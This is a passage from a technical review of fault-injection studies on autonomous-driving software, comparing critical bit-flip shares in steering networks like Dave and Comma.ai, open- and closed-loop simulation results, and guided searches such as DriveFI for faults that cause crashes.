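|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave, 5° | 2,267,185 | 4,289,160 | 52.86% | 99.56% |
| Dave, 30° | 2,092,200 | 4,289,160 | 48.78% | 99.84% |
| Dave, 60° | 1,754,487 | 4,289,160 | 40.91% | 99.85% |
| Comma.ai, 5° | 3,352,848 | 8,144,320 | 41.71% | 99.71% |
| Comma.ai, 30° | 2,679,756 | 8,144,320 | 32.90% | 98.71% |
| Comma.ai, 60° | 2,217,353 | 8,144,320 | 27.23% | 99.99% |
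| Traffic-sign classifier, wrong sign | 808,999 | 4,483,840 | 18.04% | 99.99% |

Dave's total of 4,289,160 bits is divisible by 31 but not by 32, so the count seems to omit the sign bit. Dividing by 31 bits and ten images gives 13,836 values per image, which equals 3 × 3,840 + 1,152 + 1,164. In a common copy of the network, the fourth convolution has 3,840 results, the list passed to the fully connected layers has 1,152 entries, and the first of those layers has 1,164 outputs. The team probably tested the fourth convolution at three stages (the raw sums, the sums after a constant is added, and the output of ReLU) and the other two once each. If so, the count covers about 4% of the values that Dave computes for an image and leaves out the first convolution, which has by far the most.

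The choice of layers seems to matter a great deal. For *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, researchers at the same laboratory flipped random bits in every layer of both networks except the last, again in 32-bit fixed point. Averaged over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, 20.42% of the flips were critical in Dave and 24.98% in Comma.ai. Dave's share is less than half what the 2019 count suggests, and Comma.ai is now the more sensitive network.

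The higher thresholds cannot explain the gap for Dave. Even if no bits were critical at 120 degrees, the 2019 shares would average about 35% over those four thresholds. The images and trained weights may have differed, but the most likely explanation is that the later study included the early layers. The finding that half the bits are critical therefore applies to a few of Dave's layers, and the share for the whole network is probably closer to a fifth.

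### How much comes from the number format

A fault could flip a bit in the steering angle itself, in degrees, just before it leaves the network. In the team's format, 18 of the 31 bits below the sign bit are each worth more than 5 degrees, so 58% of flips in those 31 bits would exceed the 5-degree threshold even without the network amplifying the error. The share is 52% (16 bits) for the 30-degree threshold and 48% (15 bits) for the 60-degree threshold.

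The measured shares of critical bits for Comma.ai, which outputs degrees, are 42%, 33% and 27%. The layers between the fault and the output therefore made many flips harmless, but more than half of the bits would have been critical without them. Steering networks don't need activations as large as a million, and using a number format that can represent them makes a large share of the bits dangerous to flip.

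This also explains why the threshold has so little influence. Each bit is worth twice as much as the one below it, so raising the threshold twelvefold, from 5 to 60 degrees, leaves only three fewer critical bits in the calculation above. In Dave, the same increase lowered the number of critical bits per value from about 16 to 13.

The same calculation gives a very different result in 32-bit floating point, and that result depends on the angle. When the network outputs 0.5 degrees, on a nearly straight road, only one of the 31 bits below the sign can change the angle by more than 5 degrees, compared with nine when it outputs 20 degrees. Counting in floating point would probably have given a much smaller critical share in both networks.

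The traffic-sign classifier ran in the same fixed-point format as the steering networks, yet only 18% of its tested bits were critical. This supports the view that steering networks, which have no ranking to absorb small errors, are more sensitive than classifiers, although the three networks also differ in their layers. *TensorFI* gives some further support, since Comma.ai had a higher error rate than the classifiers in its tests with one bit flip per run. The type of fault also mattered in those tests. Replacing values with random numbers, which were usually closer to the correct values, caused fewer wrong outputs than flipping bits did.

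### Degrees at the steering wheel

Chen and colleagues found no accepted definition of a wrong steering angle, so they chose 5, 30 and 60 degrees themselves. They do not say whether these angles are measured at the steering wheel or at the road wheels. In most cars, the steering wheel turns roughly 15 degrees for every degree the road wheels turn.

The images settle the question fairly well. They come from *driving datasets*, a collection by a student who describes the recordings in Towards Data Science's *How a High School Junior Made a Self-Driving Car*. The student taped a webcam to the windscreen, read the steering data from the car's internal network and calibrated them by turning the steering wheel to known positions. The labels are thus steering-wheel angles, and a network trained on them outputs steering-wheel angles too. (The download page warns readers never to drive a car with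 software trained on the images.)

The same student wrote the version of Dave that the range-restriction study cites, and judging by the 1,164 outputs, BinFI seems to have used it too. NVIDIA's original ends in a plain weighted sum. The student added the arctangent, found that it made no real difference to the steering and kept it "just for fun". Some of Dave's measured sensitivity may therefore come from the student's arctangent rather than NVIDIA's design.

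At the steering wheel, 5 degrees is a small correction. In a car with a 15-to-1 steering ratio and 2.7 metres between the axles, an error of that size turns a straight path into a curve with a radius of about 460 metres. A 5-degree threshold is strict for Comma.ai, because its steering was off by an average of 12.64 degrees per image in the range-restriction study even without any fault. The average for Dave was 3.15 degrees.

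No single threshold in degrees can be right for both 20 km/h and 100 km/h. Sixty degrees at the steering wheel corresponds to a radius of about 39 metres, which is an ordinary turn at 20 km/h. At 100 km/h the car would slide, because the turn would require a sideways grip of about twice the car's weight, more than the tyres can provide.

Two later papers, *TensorFI* and the range-restriction study, used thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees and cite BinFI for them, although BinFI used 5, 30 and 60. Only the results for 30 and 60 degrees are directly comparable with BinFI's.

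### Why half the bits does not mean half the faults

The 53% for Dave is the chance that the steering angle changes by more than 5 degrees, given that a random bit in one of the tested results has already flipped. Most faults never reach those results, because the circuit masks them or error-correcting memory repairs them. Chen and colleagues deliberately count only faults that get past these defences.

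A critical flip in an activation then produces just one wrong command. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and its wheels respond instantly to a 5-degree error at the steering wheel. In a thirtieth of a second, the car moves about a millimetre sideways and its heading changes by a tenth of a degree. If the same error lasted a whole second, the car would be about 80 centimetres off course.

Larger errors leave less room for correction, but a real steering motor cannot turn the wheel by 60 degrees within one frame. The team notes that not every critical bit would make the system fail. Tests in a driving simulator can show which ones would, but the team's tests could not because they were open-loop, meaning the steering angle never moved a car.

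### Later counts and one mistaken table

No later study seems to have repeated the full count on a steering network in another number format. The range-restriction study comes closest. It did a sampled rerun in 16-bit fixed point, and the average of 15.11% was little better than the roughly 17% in 32 bits. The researchers expected 8-bit numbers to behave similarly but did not test them.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, give far lower figures. Citing the 2019 work, their overview lists the probability that an error reaches the output as 0.0012 for Dave and 0.00092 for Comma.ai, and concludes that such networks are naturally very resilient. These numbers appear to come from the wrong table, and the critical shares for the two networks are several hundred times higher. The 2019 paper also reports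 the error in estimating the critical share by random sampling, which was up to 0.116 percentage points for Dave and 0.092 for Comma.ai with about a fifth of the exhaustive trials. The overview's figures for AlexNet and two other classifiers match the same column.

Newer floating-point studies examined other kinds of network. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) tested the stored parameters of a network that assigns each pixel to one of six classes. Flipping the top exponent bit of one of the six constants added to the class scores gave an error rate of 34%, while flipping the sign bit rarely changed the predicted class. Zhao and colleagues searched the weights of openpilot's driving network for the most harmful bit flips but did not count how many flips were harmful.

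The effect of flipping a bit in a floating-point number depends on the original value, which complicates any count of critical bits. When *TreeFI* (2026) tested ResNet8, a small image classifier, flipping the same bit had almost no effect on some activations but caused a sharp loss of accuracy on others. Its method therefore considers the range of the original value when choosing which bits to flip. A steering network would need something similar, since the number of dangerous bits in its output can rise from one to nine between a straight road and a bend.

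## When a wrong command becomes a hazard on the road

The counts of critical bits are based only on the network's output. Whether a wrong steering angle endangers anyone depends on how fast the front wheels turn, how far the car travels before the next command, and how much free road surrounds the car.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the network processes recorded images. If a fault makes it steer hard left in frame 100, frame 101 still shows the road from the lane centre, because the network's commands don't change the recording. The test shows how large the wrong command was but not where it would have taken the car. In a closed-loop test, a simulated or real car carries out the command, and the next image comes from the car's new position, so the network may be able to steer back.

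Because of this feedback, a small persistent error can be more dangerous than a large brief one. Suppose a corrupted weight adds 3 degrees to every steering angle. An open-loop test with a 5-degree threshold would classify the fault as harmless. On the road, the car drifts sideways until the network's own corrections balance the error. If the network steers back by 5 degrees for every half metre off centre, the car settles 30 cm to one side, which matters next to a concrete barrier. The same test would classify a single false command of 60 degrees as critical, although passengers might not feel it.

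### One wrong steering command at 30 m/s

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model of a car's motion. The heading changes at a rate of *v* × tan *φ* / *L*, where *v* is the speed, *φ* is the angle of the front wheels and *L* is the distance between the axles. Multiplying by *v* again gives the sideways acceleration, *v*² × tan *φ* / *L*.

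A car with 2.7 metres between its axles is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a straight motorway. Turning its front wheels by only 1.4 degrees, or the steering wheel by about 20 degrees, produces a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², roughly the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. This example assumes the acceleration cannot exceed that limit, so a false steering-wheel command of 60 degrees moves the car no further sideways than one of 20 degrees.

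If the wheels respond instantly, the car moves sideways by ½ × 8 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds. One wrong frame of 33 milliseconds moves it about 4 mm and leaves it moving sideways at 0.27 m/s. If the next command only straightens the wheels, the car drifts another 27 cm over the next second, though in practice the network would steer back to correct the drift. If the same error lasts a full second, 30 times as long, the car moves 900 times as far. That is 4 metres, more than the width of a lane, and the car is then moving sideways at 8 m/s.

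The 2019 study counts a car as out of its lane when it is 0.80 metres from the centre, which the car in this example reaches after 0.45 seconds. The correction has to start sooner than that because stopping the sideways motion takes as long as building it up did, and the car covers the same distance again in the meantime. To stay within 0.80 metres, the car has to start correcting within 0.32 seconds, or about nine frames.

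Real steering motors need time to turn the wheels. If the motor turns the steering wheel at 300 degrees a second (an assumed figure), a wrong command turns it only 10 degrees before the next frame arrives, and the car moves less than a millimetre sideways. But slow steering also delays the correction, because the motor needs another frame to turn back.

Many driving systems also smooth their commands. Suppose the software moves the steering only a fifth of the way towards each new command. A one-frame error of 10 degrees then becomes an error of 2 degrees, followed by 1.6, 1.28 and so on. These smaller errors still add up to 10, so the car's heading eventually changes by about as much as it would without smoothing. But the change is gradual, which gives later frames time to counteract it.

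### One lost braking command

Now suppose the car is heading for a stationary queue and brakes at 8 m/s². It needs 3.75 seconds and 56 metres to stop. If a fault releases the brakes for the first frame, the car is then 0.27 m/s too fast, the same speed error as in the steering example. This time no later command can correct the error, because the brakes are already at their limit. The car keeps the extra speed for the rest of the stop and needs one more metre. If it has only 56 metres, it hits the queue at 4 m/s (14 km/h), or at 22 m/s (79 km/h) if the brakes stay off for a whole second.

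With 100 metres available, the car would need to brake at only 4.5 m/s², and slightly harder braking would make up for the lost frame. Following distance therefore gives the software room to correct its errors. The 2019 study expresses this margin as

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

where *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. The car is safe as long as *δ* is positive, both ahead and to the sides. The same fault can be harmless when *δ* is 20 metres and cause a crash when it is 2.

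The opposite error, a false command to brake fully, mainly endangers the traffic behind. If it lasts one frame, it slows the car by only 0.27 m/s, but after a second the car is 8 m/s slower than the vehicle behind and the gap between them has shrunk by 4 metres.

### AVFI and Kayotee

In *AVFI* (2018), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues connected a fault injector to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and had an end-to-end network drive the car. The tool can corrupt camera images, weights and commands, and delay data moving through the system. It reports the share of trips completed in time, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the first violation.

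The published results cover camera faults and delays but not bit flips. Delaying the network's output by 30 frames, or two seconds in this simulator, caused a large rise in violations per kilometre. Each command was correct for where the car had been two seconds earlier, so in effect the car received wrong commands continuously.

*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) flips bits in the results of GPU instructions while NVIDIA's driving software drives a simulated car. It follows the resulting errors from the chip to the software, the car's motion and the surrounding traffic, since an error can disappear at any of these levels. The paper gives no numerical results because NVIDIA treats them as proprietary.

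The paper defines several measures of safety, including stopping distance, which is the distance covered while noticing a hazard, reacting to it and braking. A human driver takes about 1.75 seconds to notice a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to react. A computer needs at most one frame to notice, so a single spoiled frame doubles that time but adds only 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second.

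### Random faults in commercial driving software

In the 2019 fault-injection study, researchers flipped random bits in GPU instructions while NVIDIA's DriveAV, a modular stack, drove three simulated motorway scenarios. In 2,400 runs, 1.9% of the faults corrupted a driving command and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None of the faults caused a hazard, which the team defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane.

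In further tests with DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, the researchers overwrote the commands directly. One frame of maximum steering, throttle or braking at a random moment never caused a hazard. The software processed 7.5 images a second, so each frame lasted 133 milliseconds, long enough for the car in the motorway example to move 7 cm sideways.

Longer faults sometimes caused hazards, as in some runs with full throttle for 20 to 30 frames in a row, or about three to four seconds. In another run, 30 such frames did no harm because the software then braked until the extra speed was gone. When the team fed Apollo random wrong values for 10 to 100 frames, the car strayed up to 0.7 metres from the lane centre. That is just inside the study's limit of 0.80 metres but outside the 0.5 metres that *Kayotee* allows.

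Jha and colleagues give several reasons for the lack of hazards. Commercial systems recalculate their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a wrong value has little time to affect the car. They also combine data from several sensors, check new measurements against earlier ones and smooth the commands. In addition, the car is usually not close enough to anything to hit it.

However, only about 46 of the 2,400 random GPU faults changed a command. None of these wrong commands led to a hazard, but the sample is so small that the true share that do could still be as high as 6%.

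### Random faults in an end-to-end agent

In 2022, Jha and colleagues ran a similar campaign on an end-to-end agent in CARLA. The agent's convolutional network takes images from three front cameras and predicts four points on the path ahead, which a conventional controller turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. The team chose three risky situations, each 30 to 60 seconds long. In one, a car 25 metres ahead brakes hard; in another, a car cuts in from the next lane; and in the third, two cars collide ahead.

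For transient faults, the researchers chose one instruction at random to corrupt in each run. For permanent faults, they tested every type of instruction, 171 on the GPU and 131 on the CPU, three times in each situation. They counted accidents and path deviations, meaning runs in which the car was ever more than 2 metres from its average position in fault-free runs.

| Faults | Runs with an active fault | Hangs or crashes | Accidents | Path deviations without an accident | Harmful share, 95% confidence interval |
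|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, GPU | 1,500 | 125 (8.3%) | 2 | 4 | 0.15% to 0.87% |
| Transient, CPU | 1,068 | 440 (41.2%) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.28% |
| Permanent, GPU | 1,539 | 247 (16.0%) | 17 | 14 | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Permanent, CPU | 1,179 | 860 (72.9%) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.25% |

Transient GPU faults were harmful in 6 of 1,500 runs (0.4%), and permanent GPU faults were harmful in 31 of 1,539 (2.0%). Both accidents from transient faults happened when the self-driving car was behind the colliding cars, while 14 of the 17 accidents from permanent faults happened when another car cut in.

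A car that brakes late but stays in its lane can count as deviating because the path measure compares positions at the same moment, but a car that drifts a metre sideways across the lane marking does not count. The six harmful runs therefore may not include every hazard.

Hangs and crashes were about 20 times as common as harmful silent errors in the transient GPU runs. If the study's assumed fallback system failed in more than about 5% of hangs and crashes, these detected errors would do more harm than the silent ones.

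All these runs used the paper's protective design, in which two copies of the agent take turns processing the camera images. A transient fault affects only one copy, so every second command is still sound even if the error lingers in the faulty copy's memory. A single agent might do worse, but the paper does not report the same campaign without the second copy.

### What zero accidents can rule out

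If a fraction *p* of faults causes accidents, the chance of seeing no accidents in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the 1,068 CPU runs, which had no accidents, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.28% (approximately 3/*n*), so the data exclude higher rates with 95% confidence. Only 628 of these runs continued without a hang or crash, so the limit for undetected CPU faults is 0.48%.

The data also do not firmly establish that CPU faults are safer than GPU faults. If both were equally dangerous, there would still be about a 4% chance of all six harmful transient runs falling in the GPU group. A real difference is plausible because this agent used the CPU mainly to load and set up the program and did most of its calculations on the GPU. But that reason would not apply to a car whose CPU handles planning and control.

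The intervals for permanent faults are less meaningful because the runs were not a random sample. The team tested each instruction type three times per scenario, so the 14 accidents in the cut-in scenario could come from as few as five types. The tests also gave every type equal weight, regardless of how much of the chip it uses.

Researchers would need about three million runs without an accident to rule out a rate above one accident per million faults. At ten minutes per run, as in this campaign, those runs would take one machine 57 years. Some teams therefore use guided searches, which look for dangerous faults instead of sampling faults at random.

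### Real computers in a simulated world

The simulations in these campaigns ran the driving software on workstation processors. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the kind of embedded computer that a vehicle might carry, while a simulator supplies the images and moves the simulated car. This test includes the computer's actual timing, so a late command also reaches the simulated car late.

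*FaultGene* uses the ADDT rig, introduced in *ADDT* (2025). A workstation runs CARLA and sends camera images over a network cable to an NVIDIA Jetson board, which returns 100 commands a second. The researchers flipped bits in the software for perception, planning and control and recorded how often the car completed its mission. Faults in perception did the least damage and faults in control the most, which agrees with the findings of Wan and colleagues.

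*ADDT* reports that on sharp bends, the car completed 90.67% of its missions with one fault in the control software and 66.90% with five. If each of the five faults independently stopped 9.33% of missions, the car would complete about 61%, so the faults do not seem to make one another worse.

The researchers ran these bit-flip tests only on a modular stack. They tested PilotNet, the end-to-end network, with missing camera images. When the rig dropped 1% of the images, PilotNet completed every lane-following mission and 98.39% of the missions with sharp bends. When it dropped 10%, PilotNet completed 90.33% and 84.60%. A corrupted command is probably worse than a missing image, because a car that misses an image can hold its previous steering angle. These results are therefore little guide to how flipped bits would affect PilotNet.

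*FaultGene* aims to reduce the work of preparing such tests. A fine-tuned language model takes a driving scenario and a description of a fault and writes a program that reproduces the fault's effects. For the modular stack, 96% of its programs compiled, compared with 68% for a model without the fine-tuning. *FaultGene* estimates that preparing a fault type takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours. The runs take as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types would shrink from 440 hours to 203.

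### Why open-loop and closed-loop rates differ

| Study | Corrupted value | Result counted | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Dave | Activation in a few layers | Steering wrong by more than 5° | 53% |
| Range-restriction study, Dave | Activation in nearly any layer | Steering wrong, average of four thresholds from 15° to 120° | 20% |
| Jha and colleagues, 2019 | Result of a GPU instruction | Wrong driving command | 1.9% |
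| Jha and colleagues, 2019 | Result of a GPU instruction | Hazard | 0 (at most 0.12%) |
| Jha and colleagues, 2022 | Result of a GPU instruction | Accident or deviation over 2 m | 0.4% |
| *ADDT*, sharp bends | Value in the control software | Mission not completed | 9.3% |

The first two rows come from open-loop tests and the rest from closed-loop tests. Much of the difference between them seems to arise before a fault can affect the car's motion, and so before the car's ability to correct itself matters. In the 2019 tests (third row), only 1.9% of faults changed a command. The driving systems are too different for an exact comparison.

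One cause is where the faults were injected. Chen and colleagues corrupted finished activations, mostly in Dave's later layers, where few calculations remain that could mask an error. The GPU campaigns injected faults into instructions from the whole program. Many of those instructions calculate memory addresses or control loops, and an error there often crashes the software instead of changing the steering. At the opposite extreme, the faults in *ADDT* were close to the actuators, and the failure rate was about 20 times that of the 2022 campaign, though that rate counts uncompleted missions, which need not involve an accident.

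The choice of number format probably matters as much. The open-loop counts used 32-bit fixed point, whereas the agent in the 2022 campaign ran in PyTorch, a machine-learning library that uses 32-bit floating point by default. In the 2017 tests on AlexNet, switching from fixed to floating point reduced the share of harmful flips by a factor of 19. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a steering network, but a similar reduction would explain much of the gap.

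How long a fault lasts affects what happens once a command is wrong. Permanent GPU faults were harmful about five times as often as transient ones in 2022, even though many more of them crashed the software. In the openpilot simulations by Zhao and colleagues, weight errors chosen to steer the car to the right persisted from frame to frame and pushed it out of its lane after an average of 1.3 seconds. Random flips of two sign bits also stayed in the weights, but none caused an accident.

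Feedback helps most when a fault is short and the car has room to recover. The single-frame tests of 2019 are the clearest evidence, because they began with the worst possible command and still produced no hazard when the faults were timed at random. That result doesn't apply to every car. The 2016 version of DAVE-2, for example, has no separate controller to smooth its steering.

The rest comes from how failure is defined. At motorway speed, a 5-degree error at the steering wheel takes nearly a second to move the car out of its lane, but it is counted as a failure after one frame in the open-loop tests.

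Both kinds of test also simplify the fault. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. Less than 40% of the bit-flip events changed only a single bit, and the wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory. The permanent faults of the 2022 campaign corrupted every result of an instruction type, whereas a real defect may affect only one of the chip's many arithmetic units. The measured 2.0% could therefore be too high for a typical defect, but a more realistic pattern of errors might be harder for the network to mask.

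## Searching for the rare faults that cause crashes

To cause a crash, a fault usually has to hit a value that matters, change it by a lot, and do so when the car has little room to recover. Suppose one fault in a hundred seriously corrupts a command, and one moment in a hundred leaves too little room. Then only one random fault in 10,000 is dangerous, and a campaign of 1,000 random runs has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous fault.

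Such a campaign can still put an upper limit on the accident rate. But to fix the software, an engineer needs examples of faults that cause accidents, and random sampling may find none. Several teams therefore search for these faults by using a quick calculation to estimate how much harm each possible fault would do, then simulating only the worst candidates.

### DriveFI's model of the driving system

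Jha and colleagues built the tool DriveFI for their 2019 study. Its guided search corrupts the variables that the modules of a driving stack pass to one another, not individual bits. The team defined 41 types of fault, each a variable paired with a false value. These faults set throttle and brake commands to their minimum or maximum, double or halve speeds and positions, and relabel a pedestrian as a vehicle or delete the pedestrian. The team stopped at doubling because the software might detect a larger error. Each fault lasts for one camera frame.

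Each of the three city scenarios in the search has 2,400 frames, which makes 98,400 possible faults per scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, testing all the faults in one scenario would take 615 days.

DriveFI narrows the list with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its causes. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from what the car perceives to the raw commands, then to the smoothed commands, and then to the car's motion in the next frame. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of its direct causes. The team fitted these weights to simulator recordings, including some with random faults, because ordinary driving contains no examples of obstacles that suddenly vanish.

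DriveFI first records every variable in every frame of a fault-free "golden run". For each frame and each type of fault, it then replaces one recorded value with the false value that the fault would produce and calculates the most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next frame. From these it calculates the stopping distance and the safety margin *δ*, which is the free distance minus the stopping distance. If *δ* is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it, DriveFI lists the fault as critical. The simulator then runs every fault on the list.

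When DriveFI replaces a value with a false one, it cuts the arrows that lead into the corrupted variable, so that the false value changes the variable's effects but not its causes. Statisticians call this an intervention and write it do(*f*), where *f* is the fault. In normal driving, full throttle is a sign that the road ahead is clear. If DriveFI treated a false throttle value as an ordinary observation, it would raise the calculated probability of a clear road, which is the opposite of what the test needs.

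The paper shows why a fault's timing matters with a motorway scene in which all the cars travel at 33.5 m/s (121 km/h). Another car moves into the lane ahead, and *δ* drops from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, *δ* falls below zero, and even full braking can no longer prevent a collision.

### What the 561 faults were

DriveFI found 561 critical faults in Baidu's Apollo in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours and confirmed 460 (82%) as hazards. The team also injected faults into NVIDIA's DriveAV but did not report a guided search on that system.

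Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. The four hours exclude 54 hours of simulation, but the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios. Testing every fault in all three would have taken 1,845 days, while the search and its simulations took 58 hours, so a fairer figure is about 760 times.

The critical faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. One scenario had none, because the other vehicles stayed out of the car's lane. In the other two, faults were critical when they removed a pedestrian just as the software first registered the pedestrian, or made the car accelerate just as it began to brake. One of these two also had critical frames on bends with no car ahead to follow.

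False throttle values made up 24% of the critical faults, false inputs to the controller 18%, and false obstacle types 15%. Steering values that led to lane violations made up only 1.4%, or about eight faults. This fits the earlier motorway examples, where the car could recover from one frame of wrong steering but not always from one lost braking command.

The study describes 95% of the confirmed hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian, but it counts any gap of less than one metre as a hazard. In the scenario for which the paper gives distances, the median closest approach was 0.32 metres with the chosen faults and 11.19 metres without them. Many of the "accidents" may therefore have been near misses.

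The guided search was far more efficient than random injection, though part of the difference comes from comparing different faults in different software. The team's 5,000 random experiments took several weeks and produced no hazard, but 2,400 of them flipped bits in GPU instructions in NVIDIA's software, where few of the flips changed a command. The guided search began with extreme false values in Apollo. Its 460 confirmed hazards are 0.16% of the 295,200 faults on the full list, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have produced about eight hazards.

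The 82% figure also does not measure how many dangerous faults DriveFI missed, because the team simulated the faults that the model flagged but did not systematically check the ones it rejected. The model predicts only one frame ahead and treats the relationships between variables as linear, so it could easily miss a fault whose effects build up over several frames.

### Ranking the weights of two driving networks

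A neural network has millions of weights to search but no named variables such as "throttle". Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, ranked the weights by importance and corrupted the highest-ranked ones.

The experiments tested two systems in the CARLA simulator. One, Learning by Cheating, is an end-to-end research agent with 21.3 million weights. Its network takes an image from a front camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs five points on the path ahead for a controller to follow. The other, openpilot, uses a network called Supercombo, which has 5.8 million weights in the version tested.

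In the main experiments, each fault flipped two bits of one weight in 32-bit floating point. Learning by Cheating has about 10.5 billion possible faults of this kind. (The paper gives 21.1 billion because it counts each pair of bits twice.)

The importance score of a weight is

*I* = (*g* × *w*)²

where *w* is the weight and *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the network's prediction error changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*, so the prediction error changes by roughly −*g* × *w*. Squaring this gives a large score to any weight whose loss would make a big difference in either direction. The formula comes from research on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting unimportant weights. The team calculated the gradients on recordings of real driving.

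A flipped bit rarely sets a weight to zero, though, so the score can be misleading. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 has a score of 1, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 20 has a score of 0.04. But if a fault adds 1 to either weight, the estimated change in the prediction error is 2 for the first and 20 for the second. When a flip makes a weight extremely large, a gradient-based estimate is useless.

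Each run followed the same curved road in cloudy weather, and the fault was present from the start. The team chose 1,000 fault sites for the random campaign.

| System | Corrupted weight | Following too closely | Out of lane | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | None | No car ahead | 0% | 0% |
| Learning by Cheating | Random | No car ahead | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Learning by Cheating | One of the top 500 | No car ahead | 12% | 12% |
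| Learning by Cheating | One of the top 50 | No car ahead | 14% | 14% |
| openpilot | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| openpilot | Random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| openpilot | One of the top 500 | 3.3% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| openpilot | One of the top 50 | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% |

In Learning by Cheating, hazards began within one to two seconds, and every hazard ended in an accident. Targeting the top 50 weights raised the accident rate from 5.9% to 14%.

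The ranking made a bigger difference in openpilot, where lane departures became 27 times as common. At least one hazard occurred in 22.7% of the runs with a top-50 weight, compared with 2.6% of those with a random weight. Accidents stayed rare, partly because openpilot handed control back to the driver in about a fifth of the runs. Even without faults, the car touched or crossed a lane line in 10% of openpilot runs, so the team counted a lane departure as a hazard only if the car went beyond a set distance, such as 10 centimetres, while travelling above a certain speed.

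### Bit position and layer depth

Schmedding and colleagues also varied the number and position of the flipped bits in Learning by Cheating. A single flip in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and a single flip in the fraction. The number format explains this order, because two randomly placed flips hit at least one of the eight exponent bits 44% of the time, and three flips do so 59% of the time.

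The top exponent bit may account for most of the accidents in the random campaign. Of the 496 possible pairs of bits, 31 include it, or 6.25%, which is close to the measured accident rate of 5.9%. Flipping this bit makes almost any weight enormous, whatever its importance score. That would explain why ranking weights by importance helped so little in this network, since the choice of weight matters mainly for milder flips.

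Error-correcting memory would repair the single exponent flip, the most harmful of the four types, but it can miss a triple flip. Triple flips are therefore the most worrying result for a computer with such memory.

To examine the effect of depth, the team chose one fault in each of four layers of Learning by Cheating. The faults in layers 10, 30 and 37 caused an accident in every run, and the one in layer 38, close to the output, did so in 84.7%. Limiting the values inside the network prevented every accident from the faults in layers 10 and 30 but few from those in layers 37 and 38. The team attributes the lower accident rate near the output to early errors having more layers to spread through. With only one fault per layer, though, the difference could also come from the particular weights chosen. The ranking gives the team's explanation some separate support, since the highest-scoring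 weights of both networks were concentrated in the early layers.

A fault can also have no effect until the car receives a particular command. Learning by Cheating has four output branches, one for each command, and uses only the branch for the current command. In one test, a fault in the left-turn branch misplaced one of the five path points, so the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall. The same fault would have looked harmless on a road without left turns.

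### Choosing the moment as well

The danger of a fault also depends on what the car is doing. *FaultGene* reports that, with 10% of the camera images missing, a modular stack on the ADDT rig completed 94% of the missions in which it followed another vehicle, but only 55% of those in which it overtook one.

A search for faults that cause crashes can wait for a risky situation before injecting a fault. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) did this with faulty sensor data in openpilot. They first identified unsafe situations and then triggered faults in them, which exposed more types of hazard than random injection did.

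STAFI (SpatioTemporal-Aware Fault Injection) applies the same idea to a network's weights. Zhao and colleagues started from the importance ranking in the 2024 study, then compared individual bit flips by how much they changed the driving behaviour. They injected the flips that changed it most when the traffic situation left little margin for error.

The team withdrew the paper on 20 April 2026, two weeks after submitting it, citing problems with how it injected faults and analysed their timing. Its results are therefore not established, including the finding that chosen bit flips pushed the car out of its lane in 68% of openpilot runs. They still show what this kind of test measures.

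| Two flipped bits | Time of the fault | Following too closely | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Close to the fault-free rate | 1% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the choice of moment. Choosing the moment as well cut the average time before a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds, but raised collisions with the vehicle ahead only from 21.5% to 24.5% of runs. This comparison is especially uncertain because the team itself questioned parts of its work, including the timing analysis.

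The two percentages in the last row are averages over five groups of tests, each aimed at a different driving error: acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering left or right. The lane departure rate ranged from 32.5% in the acceleration group to 100% in the steering-right group, so the average depends on which errors the team chose to target. Without the acceleration group, it would have been 87% instead of 76%.

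Someone could misuse such a search to tamper with a car, but that is a security problem and has little bearing on random hardware faults.

The main tests also used an old version of openpilot. Zhao and colleagues reported that in 40 runs with the redesigned 16-bit network of the newer version 0.10.3, the car followed too closely in 35% and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. The release notes, *openpilot v0.10.3*, describe a new driving model, but version 0.11.0 has since followed.

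### Two results for the same weight ranking

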